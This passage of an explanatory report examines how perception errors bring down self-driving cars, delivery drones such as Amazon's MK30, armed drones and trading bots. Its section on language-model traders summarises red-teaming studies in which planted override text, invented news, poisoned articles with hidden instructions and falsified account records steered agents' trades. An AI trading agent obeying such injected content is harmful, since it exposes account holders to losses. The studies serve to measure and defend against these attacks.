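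Most misses are probably harmless, because the model counts any braking of at least 2 metres per second squared as a hazard, and the car ahead often speeds up again. But nobody has measured what proportion are harmless, and Popov and colleagues had to assume the accident rates after a miss. They also describe their miss probabilities as "likely very optimistic".

The model also has a problem with its traffic data. In the recordings, one change of state occurred only twice and another from the same starting state occurred 2,599 times, yet their rates in the model are 1,800 and 948 an hour. If the two compete at those rates, the simulated car makes the rare change about twice as often as the common one. Developers can use the model to see which assumptions matter, but its accident figures are not forecasts. The flooded-road and Tempe cases are better evidence that planning failures matter,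 though they cannot show that such failures dominate.

### Prediction errors inside a network

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could read the predicted paths in the system's log, but an end-to-end network may not record any. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such predictions inside three driving models. One learned by copying recorded drivers, another learned by trial and error in a simulator, and the third forecasts the paths of several vehicles at once.

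Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers, to identify which of 64 squares around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. In simulated collisions, the model trained by copying had a clearly stronger signal for the area around the car only in the last second before impact. The model trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, though this result is based on far fewer collisions. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared for that last second would still be moving at about 14 metres per second at impact.

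Jeon and colleagues then altered a network's internal prediction for one nearby vehicle and used another probe to read the car's own planned path. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the copying model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for the forecaster. The researchers changed only the prediction, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the prediction affects the plan. The plan did not change in more than a third of all cases.

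In 147 of these 181 interventions, the researchers inserted a false prediction that another vehicle would enter the car's path, to see whether the plan would avoid it. Only 34 corrected a wrong prediction. The probes also read intended paths, so a changed plan does not show that the car would have avoided a collision on the road.

The late warning signal has other possible explanations. Each square was 12.5 metres wide, enough to cover three lanes, so a probe could fail to distinguish a car staying in the next lane from one cutting in. The analysis also included only episodes that ended in collisions, which excluded any in which a network recognised a threat early and avoided it.

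These models are not fully end-to-end either, because they receive recorded vehicle positions and maps instead of camera images. The experiment shows how a wrong prediction can affect a plan even when the input positions are accurate. It leaves out the errors that cameras and lidar would add.

More training data helped the networks ignore distant vehicles, but they still did not clearly single out nearby ones that were getting closer. Two of the models even drove worse when the researchers removed all other traffic, which should have made driving easier. They had apparently learned to rely on other cars as a cue.

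*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related shortcut, in which a network that imitates human drivers learns to continue the car's current motion regardless of the consequences. Li and colleagues instead train the planner on 8,192 possible paths per scene, including bad ones, which a simulator scores for collisions, progress and other results. On a standard benchmark, their system scored 98.8 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, against 97.7 for an older system with the same basic perception design. The gain probably came largely from better planning, but the perception network may also have improved because it was trained together with the planner.

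## How perception errors bring down drones

A drone needs estimates of its height, speed and tilt to stay in the air, so an error in any of them affects the motors within a fraction of a second. A car that misjudges its position by a metre may leave its lane, but it can still brake.

### From a wrong estimate to the motors

Without corrections from other instruments, the position filter's prediction from motion sensors is useful only for seconds. An accelerometer cannot separate gravity from other acceleration, so the filter subtracts gravity using its estimate of the drone's tilt. If that estimate is wrong by 1 degree, about 0.171 metres per second squared of gravity looks like sideways acceleration. The resulting position error after t seconds is

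½ × 0.171 × t²,

which is 8.6 metres after 10 seconds and 77 metres after 30.

Satellite positioning normally keeps this error small. When jamming or tall buildings block the signals, a downward-facing camera can take over by measuring how fast the ground moves through the image:

speed = height × angular speed of the ground.

If a drone is 10 metres up and the ground moves across its camera's view at 0.3 radians per second, the drone is flying at 3 metres per second. If the filter's height estimate is 12 metres, it calculates 3.6, and a controller trying to hold 3 metres per second slows the drone to 2.5. Small errors also add up, because the camera measures movement rather than position. A steady 1 per cent error in speed puts the drone 10 metres off course after a kilometre, unless it can correct its position by recognising a landmark, as the Abu Dhabi racing drone did with its gates.

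The controller turns the difference between the drone's target and estimated positions into a desired speed, then into a desired tilt and thrust, and finally into a speed for each motor. If a drone is hovering at 10 metres and its height estimate jumps to 12, the controller reduces thrust until the estimate returns to 10, by which point the drone is actually at 8. The same 2-metre error at a true height of 1.5 metres would fly the drone into the ground.

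NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity lost one camera image about 54 seconds into its sixth flight, which gave every later image the wrong timestamp (Grip, 2021, *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*). The images were fine, but the software kept correcting for movement at the wrong moments, and the helicopter rocked back and forth by more than 20 degrees. It still landed safely, partly because the software ignores the camera in the last phase of descent.

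Ingenuity crashed on its final flight on Mars, in January 2024, because its camera had too little to track. The helicopter navigated by following visible features such as stones, but it was flying over smooth ripples of sand. According to *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the navigation system ran short of features about 20 seconds after take-off. The investigators think the helicopter most likely then touched down with too much sideways speed, hit the slope of a ripple and tipped so sharply that its rotor blades snapped. Drones that navigate this way on Earth have the same problem over snow, calm water and plain floors.

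Some researchers avoid drift by not estimating position at all. In *Learning Vision-Based Agile Flight via Differentiable Physics* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained a network to turn images showing the distance to nearby objects directly into flight commands. It completed 90 per cent of runs through complex surroundings, compared with 60 per cent for the best earlier method, and flew a drone through a real forest at up to 20 metres per second. But a delivery drone still needs a position estimate to reach the customer's garden, and a 10 per cent failure rate would be too high for it to operate.

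### Motors that stopped in mid-air

A small error in a drone's height estimate usually has a small effect, but wrongly detecting a landing can make the drone crash. The software should stop the motors after landing, because spinning propellers can injure people or tip the drone over. Stopping them in the air removes both lift and steering. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power while hovering at 66 metres hits the ground after about 3.7 seconds, at about 36 metres per second.

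Software can guard against this by requiring several signs of a landing at once. The PX4 autopilot checks that a multicopter is barely moving, is not rotating and needs little thrust, and that these conditions last. A drone hovering high up would fail the thrust test even if its height reading were zero.

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones shut down their motors in the air at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 takes off vertically and then flies forward on wings. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its landing pad and cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet (56 metres).

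The lidar on each drone had given false heights, and the software registered a landing. Documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that Bloomberg reviewed trace the false readings to a software update. The update made the lidar more sensitive, according to DroneDJ (2025). A more sensitive lidar is more likely to pick up echoes from droplets or dust just below the aircraft.

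Accounts conflict on whether it was raining. Bloomberg describes light rain and, citing the NTSB, says the update made rain more likely to confuse the sensors. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the board's final report found no rain in the area that day. The NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", with no mention of rain. The same record lists visual flying conditions, which light rain does not rule out.

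The final report should count more than other accounts, so these crashes are best attributed to a software update. The weather records could have missed a brief shower, but the official cause does not include rain.

There is no published evidence that a neural network was involved, and ordinary software can compare a lidar height with a threshold without one. Amazon declined to tell Bloomberg how its altitude system works, so it may still use one. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025) gives an "AI malfunction" as the cause, but an AI system wrote that entry, and the OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views.

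The previous model, the MK27, also confirmed landings with two squat switches, metal prongs under the aircraft that were pushed in when it touched the ground. One of three people familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, detected one. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. The reason is unclear, but one of the three people suggested that the drone no longer needed to land in customers' gardens, since it drops packages from about 13 feet.

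Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. The company also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports that Amazon told the New York Post it now uses "multiple sensor inputs" to prevent false readings from causing crashes.

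Amazon is right that nobody has tested an MK30 with the old switches. But under the voting rule as described, a false lidar reading could have stopped the motors only if at least one switch had also failed. Amazon later used several inputs, which addresses the same weakness.

The company paused commercial deliveries in January 2025 to change the drone's software, but said the December crashes were not the "primary reason" (NewsTalk 870, 2025). It later said that dust in the Phoenix area could, in extremely rare cases, cause wrong altitude readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the changes on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

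### The speed limit set by sight

A drone with a perfect position estimate can still hit something that it detects too late. For a detection range d, a delay t and a deceleration a, the stopping-distance formula used for cars gives a fastest safe speed of

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

For a detection range of 40 metres, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is

√(2.25 + 400) − 1.5 ≈ 18.6 metres per second.

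| Detection range | Fastest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 5.7 m/s |
| 10 m | 8.6 m/s |
| 20 m | 12.7 m/s |
| 40 m | 18.6 m/s |
| 80 m | 26.8 m/s |

Range matters more than delay here. Halving the range from 40 to 20 metres lowers the limit by 5.8 metres per second, while doubling the delay to 0.6 seconds lowers it by only 1.3.

Thin wires are dangerous because drones can detect them only at short range. A camera with 1,280 pixels across a 90-degree view shows a cable 10 millimetres thick as one pixel wide at 6.4 metres. If the drone can't detect the cable from farther away, the fastest it can fly and still stop in time is about 6.6 metres per second. Software can sometimes find a fainter line by following it across the image, but a cable against dark trees may have almost no contrast.

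Measuring the distance to a wire is also hard. With paired cameras, software calculates distance from how far an object shifts between the two images. A level wire looks the same along its whole length, so if the cameras are side by side, the software cannot match points on the wire between the images. Lidar avoids that problem, but rows of laser pulses 0.2 degrees apart are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a level cable can lie between two rows and be missed.

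*Safety-Assured High-Speed Navigation for MAVs* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small lidar drone that keeps an escape route while flying fast. It repeatedly plans two paths, a fast one that may cross space the lidar has not yet covered and a backup that stays within space already known to be empty. In real-world tests, the drone flew at more than 20 metres per second and avoided thin obstacles. Its failure rate was lower than that of earlier planning methods by a factor of about 36.

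The MK30 cruises at up to 73 miles per hour (33 metres per second). To stop with the delay and braking used above, it would need to detect an obstacle from about 116 metres away. It flies on wings at that speed, so it would normally turn or climb instead, which takes less distance if the obstacle is narrow.

### Amazon's collisions with a crane, cables and a building

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an unofficial copy of the board's record, gives the timeline for the first drone:

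| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it |
| About midday | The next scan is due |

The crane was therefore not yet standing when the crew checked, and it stood for almost two hours before the collision. Its operator estimated its height at 197 feet, and the drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet, so even if both figures were exact, the drones would have cleared it by only about three feet.

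Both drones suffered substantial damage, and a battery caught fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, although Quartz cites a CNBC report that medical staff checked someone for smoke inhalation.

The second drone left the delivery centre at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) does not say whether Amazon knew about the first collision by then. If it did, Amazon could have prevented the second collision by halting launches, without any improvement in perception.

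The height of the impacts is also unclear from the flight data. The first drone was last recorded 150 feet short of the crane, at an altitude of about 200 feet, but the crane operator said both drones hit at 150 to 165 feet. The second drone dropped from about 200 feet to 60 feet in four seconds and was last recorded 160 feet beyond the crane. It may have been falling after the collision, but the data don't show when the descent began.

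Neither factual record gives a probable cause. The morning scan explains why Amazon's staff had not marked the crane as an obstacle, but not why the drones failed to avoid it. Their perception system may have missed the crane or detected it too late, or the software may not have responded to a correct detection. Fog and glare from a wet lens are unlikely explanations, since the weather was clear and calm with 10 miles of visibility.

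The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a US pilots' group, argued that two crashes into one obstacle indicated a systemic problem. The crashes do suggest a shared cause, but it could have been the outdated scan, the common route or the drones' perception. Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after that, according to *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025).

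Cables have twice brought down Amazon's MK30 drones after a delivery. Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* reports that a drone climbing away from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025 struck what Amazon called a "thin, overhead internet cable". It then made a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone scans for a clear spot and lands. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB did not.

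That landing manoeuvre also depends on perception. In a February 2025 test, Amazon's staff put a cart in the delivery area and deliberately flew another drone above an MK30 hovering there. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) records that the flight ended in a collision with substantial damage.

The second cable strike, on 20 November 2026, did more damage. After delivering shampoo in Huntington Woods, Michigan, an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed and lost a propeller. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* reports that the drone landed on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed and became tangled in power lines. Nobody was injured. The customer, Jim Brennan, had noticed the danger from the ground: "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire" (Kimmins (2026), in *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly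 Wrong*).

A drone that climbs straight up needs to detect obstacles above it, and cameras that face forwards and down do not cover that area. Published accounts do not establish whether the MK30's sensors covered it or whether the system detected either cable. The FAA and the NTSB are still investigating the Michigan crash, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026).

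Even less is known about the MK30 that crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in early February 2026. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) reports minimal damage and no fire, and says Amazon and the FAA were investigating. Investigators do not appear to have published a cause. OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage*, another AI-generated entry, reports a small grass fire and calls the crash a direct result of the AI system's "malfunction or failure", without an investigator's finding to support it. A drone could hit a building because it lost track of its position, failed to detect a wall or had a broken motor.

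### Target recognition in armed drones

The dangerous perception error for a delivery drone is usually failing to detect an object, whereas a false alarm in an armed drone can kill a civilian. In many armed designs, an operator selects an object in the video, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. In more autonomous designs, a network trained on categories such as tanks and lorries can select the object itself.

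If the network selects the wrong object, the guidance software steers towards it as accurately as towards the right one. Even after a correct selection, if a tank passes behind a tree just as a van comes out, the tracking software may attach the tank's track to the van. There is little time to notice either error, because at 300 metres a vehicle 3 metres wide spans between 5 and 6 pixels on a camera with 640 pixels across a 60-degree view, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers that distance in ten seconds.

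When most vehicles in an area are civilian, a network with high overall accuracy can still wrongly select many of them as targets. Suppose an area contains 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones. A network that recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones classifies about 95 per cent of all vehicles correctly. But it flags 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so 73 per cent of its proposed targets are civilian.

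The little public evidence from military users shows how much performance depends on conditions. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%* (Tucker, 2021, Defense One) describes an experimental US programme that looked for missiles. Its developers had trained it on images taken at an angle, and it did badly on images taken from almost directly above, an example of the distribution shift that also affects cars. Major General Daniel Simpson said that it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, and that it was confident when it was wrong.

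Maven is a US military system that searches drone and satellite images for targets. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024) reports that it identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and below 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers. These figures concern older software that people used to find targets, and current networks may do much better. The figures are still more informative than a demonstration, because the users had reason to admit failures.

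Evidence from combat is weaker. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used weapons, such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not document a case in which a drone selected and killed a particular person on its own, though many news stories treated the reported use as the first killing by an autonomous drone. The manufacturer said that an operator has to choose the target.

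Mistaken drone strikes can also result from human error rather than a neural network's. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after military personnel mistook an aid worker for a militant.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reports that autonomous navigation raised drones' success in reaching targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Much of that gain could come from drones staying on course after jamming cuts the link to their operators. The figures do not show how well the software recognises targets, such as how often it would choose the right object among civilian vehicles.

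Outsiders can rarely check a maker's claims about a drone's choice of target. The explosion destroys the drone and often the object it hit, armies keep their footage secret, and makers decide which videos to release. A useful test would report misses and false alarms separately, and would include civilian vehicles, decoys and bad weather. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a network wrongly selects a civilian vehicle in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters with one, testers would need about 300 independent encounters without an error.

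## How trading bots act on a wrong reading of the market

A single wrong forecast is routine for a trading bot. A perception error can do serious harm either by slightly lowering the bot's accuracy over thousands of trades or by leading it to take one very large position.

### From the order book to an order

The best bid is the highest price anyone in the order book offers to pay, and the best ask is the lowest price anyone will accept. The gap between them is the spread, and the point halfway between them is the mid-price, which order-book networks usually forecast. If the best bid is $99.99 and the best ask is $100.01, the mid-price is $100. A bot that buys and immediately sells loses the 2-cent spread, or 2 basis points.

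One common input is the imbalance between the orders at those two prices:

(shares bid − shares offered) ÷ (shares bid + shares offered).

With 900 shares bid and 300 offered, the imbalance is 0.5, which suggests that the price will rise. But suppose one trader placed 600 of those bids and plans to cancel them before anyone can accept. Without them, the imbalance is zero. Placing orders with the intent to cancel them is called spoofing, and it is illegal in the United States.

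A language model can turn news or social media posts into a trade without a separate forecast. A trading bot also needs an accurate record of its account, including its cash, holdings and pending orders.

The trading rule compares the expected gain with the cost and chooses between two main types of order. A market order trades at once at the best prices available, but a large one pushes the price against the bot. A limit order waits at a chosen price, which can save the spread, but it tends to trade when the forecast is wrong. If the bot bids $99.99 and correctly forecasts a rise, the price may move up before anyone sells to it, but if the forecast is wrong, sellers accept the bid straight away. A bot can therefore forecast well and still lose money through a planning error in how it places orders.

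### How much accuracy a bot can afford to lose

Suppose the price moves by m in one direction or the other after each trade, the bot forecasts the direction correctly with probability p, and each trade costs c in spread and fees. The expected profit per trade is

(2p − 1)m − c.

With m = 10 and c = 4 basis points, small changes in accuracy decide whether the bot makes money:

| Accuracy | Expected profit per trade (basis points) |
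|---|---|
| 72% | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0 |
| 62% | −1.6 |
| 50% | −4.0 |

A bot that makes 1,000 trades a day of $10,000 each would earn about $400 a day at 72 per cent accuracy and lose about $1,600 a day at 62 per cent.

The break-even accuracy is (1 + c/m) ÷ 2, where c is the cost of a trade and m is the size of the price move. With a cost of 4 basis points and a move of 10, the bot must be right 70 per cent of the time to break even. If it trades only when it expects a move of 20 basis points, it needs 60 per cent. If costs double while m stays at 10, it needs 90 per cent. Spreads often widen in turbulent markets, so a bot's costs can rise just as its forecasts get worse.

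A fall from 72 to 62 per cent stands out clearly from bad luck only after about 100 independent trades. A fast bot makes that many in minutes, but one that trades once a week needs about two years.

### Order-book networks on newer data

Published accuracy scores often do not hold in new markets. *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (2023) compared 15 networks that forecast whether a price will rise, fall or stay about the same. It used the F1 score, which drops with both misses and false alarms. On a well-known set of Finnish data from 2010, the best network scored 82.6 per cent. On data from the US exchange NASDAQ, it scored 61.2 per cent for 2021 and 59.2 per cent for 2022.

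The researchers retrained the networks on the newer data, so the fall does not show how quickly a trained bot goes out of date. They suggest that the NASDAQ data is harder to forecast and that developers had fitted their designs too closely to the Finnish set. Even on the Finnish set, the researchers could not reproduce some of the published results. One network with a published score of 87.3 per cent reached only 59.4 per cent when they reran it, although missing code and settings may explain part of the gap.

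These scores cannot replace p in the profit formula, because they also count correct forecasts of no change, and a bot would not trade on those. In the study's trading simulation on the 2021 data, profit was far from guaranteed.

Using a model on a different stock can affect its performance as much as using it in a different year. *Painting the market* (2025) reports that an order-book model trained on Google's shares generalised only weakly to Intel's.

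A bot can partly compensate for misreading the market by trading only on its most reliable forecasts. *UQ-LOB* (Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on that estimates the size of the next price move, and the uncertainty of that estimate, using recent stretches of the order book whose outcomes are already known. In tests on seven cryptocurrencies, with forecasts 5 to 15 seconds ahead, keeping only the most confident tenth raised the average F1 score for rises and falls by 0.11 to 0.15.

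For large moves over 5 seconds, the most confident forecasts scored 0.88 for falls and 0.83 for rises. These scores count only moves that turned out to be large, and a bot can't know which moves those will be when it trades. The test data also came from two to four weeks after the training data ended, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the forecasts would work in a market that has changed more.

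### When a learned hedge stops working

Banks also train networks to reduce risk. A call option gives its owner the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, so it usually loses value when the asset's price falls. The owner can hedge with a short sale of some of the asset, which gains value when the price falls. Standard formulas such as Black-Scholes give the amount to sell. In deep hedging, a network learns the amount from simulated or historical prices.

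Risk.net's *Deep hedging strays when volatility gets rough* reported that a learned hedge did 30 per cent worse than conventional hedging in the most realistic simulations. The figure probably comes from *Deep Hedging under Rough Volatility* (Horvath, Teichmann and Žurič, 2021), since another Risk.net article, *Rough volatility's steampunk vision of future finance*, names Horvath as an author of the study. The simulations varied a parameter called H. When H is below 0.5, lower values make volatility (the size of price swings) more jagged, and past volatility helps to forecast future volatility. The table shows average squared hedging errors, so lower is better.

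| H | Conventional hedge | Original network | Redesigned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 1.16 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

At H = 0.2 the original network's squared error was 29 per cent higher, so its typical error was about 13 per cent larger. But Horvath and colleagues consider a value of about 0.1 closer to real markets, and there the original network beat the conventional hedge by 20 per cent. It was weaker at other values because it didn't carry information forward from one day to the next. The redesigned network does, and it beat the conventional hedge at every value, even though that hedge used the simulated market's true parameters. The 30 per cent figure is therefore evidence against one design in some simulations, not against learned hedging in general.

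In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained networks to hedge S&P 500 call options and tested them on real data from each year from 2015 to 2023. When the index falls, investors usually expect bigger price swings, which makes options more valuable and offsets part of the call's loss. The networks learned to rely on this pattern and sold less of the index short than Black-Scholes would have. On their training objective, which penalised daily losses, they did significantly better than Black-Scholes in five of the nine years.

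In 2022 the index fell by 19.9 per cent, but the usual softening of the call's losses almost disappeared. On days when both the index and the call fell, the network's hedge recovered 92 per cent of the call's average loss, while the Black-Scholes hedge recovered about 101 per cent. The relationship between the network's inputs had changed, although the inputs themselves looked familiar. Zernikov left out trading costs, which would affect both hedges.

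Using more historical data doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) explains that a longer record gives more precise estimates, but more of it reflects market conditions that no longer hold. Training on deliberately altered price paths may help. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) found that small shifts in the input data made standard learned hedges perform much worse, and that networks trained on such shifts held up better.

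### False news and real price moves

A bot can interpret a headline correctly and still lose money because the headline is false. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. The index recovered within minutes of the denials.

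On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on the same platform. The S&P 500 dipped by a few tenths of a per cent and quickly recovered.

The largest of the three moves was a rise on 7 April 2025, when markets were falling over new US tariffs. CNBC and Reuters repeated a false headline that President Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from a loss to a gain of about 3 per cent, adding more than $2 trillion in value. It fell back below the previous close after the White House denied the story.

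None of the three episodes is good evidence that a neural network misread the news, because the price moves are on record but claims about who traded are mostly guesswork. Three minutes is long enough for people to read a post and sell. Some programs follow prices alone, so they would have sold in 2013 without processing the tweet. Firms that normally offer to buy may also have withdrawn their bids, which lets a price drop on very little trading. In 2025, human traders had a good reason to act, since two major news organisations had carried the story.

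Speed makes false news more dangerous for a bot, because checking a story can take longer than trading on it. Suppose a bot that buys on a headline gains 1 per cent if the story is true and loses 3 per cent if it is false. It should buy only if the story has more than a 75 per cent chance of being true, even before trading costs. But a bot that waits can miss gains when the news is true. Two days after the false tariff headline, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5 per cent that day. A bot that had stopped trusting such headlines could have missed that rise.

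### Experiments on language-model traders

The brokers Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public.com now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Wang and Saxena tested how easily false information could sway such an agent in about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and made each decision in a single step. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed 14 per cent of decisions, while invented news changed 62 per cent. The agent responded to surface signs of credibility. Some false claims lost all their effect when the researchers removed those signs without changing the claims.

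A larger model resisted some kinds of false content, but invented facts still changed 93 per cent of its decisions. The newer GPT-5 did no better. Splitting the work among several agents helped only in some arrangements. False content changed 9 per cent of decisions when one agent combined the others' reports, but 74 per cent when the agents debated as equals.

These rates overstate the likely financial damage, because any change in the action or the number of shares counted as a success. A slightly smaller purchase counted as much as selling everything. The agent was also much simpler than a professional trading system.

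In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a team of trading agents on four US stocks and Bitcoin and measured the financial results. They used data from early 2026 to avoid look-ahead bias, and planted false articles or hidden instructions in a tenth of the relevant content. On days when the system would otherwise have chosen differently, this changed 19 to 30 per cent of its decisions to the attacker's choice.

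When the researchers interfered directly with the agent that made the final trading decisions, they changed 97 per cent of them, but the median effect of a successful change on a $100,000 account was $0. One likely reason is that the simulated account could not sell short, so a false "sell" did nothing when the account held no shares.

False information also does more harm when it all points the same way. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) fed agents false social-media posts about Apple. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did little damage. When three-quarters of the posts the agents used were false and negative, a team of agents lost 4.4 percentage points of return over the month, and a single agent lost 5.4.

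That test covered only November 2021, when Apple's shares rose by about 10%, so any false story that made an agent hold fewer shares would have cost it money. The same posts might have saved it money in a month when the shares fell.

### A false record of the bot's own account

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of trading agent on a replay of US stock prices from October 2025. One chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and trade. Each started with $5,000. In one experiment, the researchers falsified what the agents read about their own holdings but left the market data and the real account records unchanged.

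| Agent | Return with correct records | Return with false records |
|---|---|---|
| Chose its own steps | 7.81% | 9.83% |
| Followed fixed steps | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The fixed-step agent kept selling shares because its record always showed that it held some. Suppose an agent wants to hold 5 shares and starts with 10, but its record still shows 10 after every sale. It sells 5 shares in each session, so after 20 sessions it is 90 shares short. The real agent built up a huge short position in a rising market. A drone can fail in the same way, as when the helicopter tested at White Sands descended because false satellite signals indicated that it was rising. In both cases the action would have been sensible if the estimate had been correct, and taking it did not correct the estimate.

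The other agent's record always showed that it held none of a particular stock, so it kept buying more. Its return rose because the stock rose, so the higher return is not evidence that the bot's perception was sound. Its average exposure and the swings in its portfolio's value also rose, so the same error would have cost it money in a falling market.

Yan and colleagues left out fees and the effect of the agents' own orders on prices. The fixed-step agent's positions averaged about 6.5 times its capital, and a real broker would probably have closed them long before the agent lost 61 per cent. Results also varied for reasons other than the tampering. The fixed-step agent returned 5.83 per cent when given fake news, but only about 1 per cent without interference in the other tests. With one month of data, small differences between agents mean little.

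An agent can also get its own holdings wrong when no one has altered the record of them. In another test, the researchers supplied false prices that crashed and then recovered. The agent bought during the false crash and sold everything in the recovery. The next day it decided to do nothing because it wrongly counted nine Apple shares as still in its account.

### Public trials with real money

Live trials avoid look-ahead bias. In Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, eight leading AI models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four contests, with $10,000 each per contest. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable (ThinkAdvisor, 2026, carrying Bloomberg's reporting from May 2026).

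Perception was only part of the problem. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said the models did not know how much weight to give to each factor that moves a stock. They also mistimed trades, chose the wrong sizes and traded too often, which are mostly planning errors. In one contest, the best performer, Grok 4.20, made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. If each trade had used a fifth of the account and cost 4 basis points of the trade's value, trading costs alone would have taken about 1.3 per cent of Grok's account and 11 per cent of Qwen's.

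Other trials had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. A single profitable model proves little, because if each of eight models independently had a 30 per cent chance of finishing in profit, at least one would do so 94 per cent of the time.

Models do better on narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm that uses language models, reported that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of company earnings estimates 68 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. This figure can't be used as p in the profit formula, because a share price may already reflect the change in earnings.

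The two-week trials were too short to separate skill from luck, and the models lacked the data and fast trading systems of a large hedge fund. Newer models may also do better. However, organisers often use the contests to promote their own products, and Nof1 is developing a system for people who want to build trading agents.

Individual success stories are even weaker evidence. Bloomberg Law's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) describes a software engineer whose bot did not chase a jump in Nvidia's shares and so avoided an estimated $10,000 loss in its first week. Other successful bots may go unreported, since a firm with a profitable one has good reason to keep it secret.

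### How bots amplify one another's selling

One bot's mistake usually costs only its owner, but similar bots can turn a small fall in prices into a large one. Suppose every 1 per cent fall triggers sales that push the price down by another k per cent. Those sales trigger more, and an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to

1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k) per cent,

as long as k is below 1.

| k | Total fall |
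|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |

If k is 0.8 when all the bots in a market follow the same rule, it would be about 0.4 if only half of them did. The total fall would then be two-thirds smaller. When k reaches 1, the selling continues until other buyers step in or the exchange halts trading.

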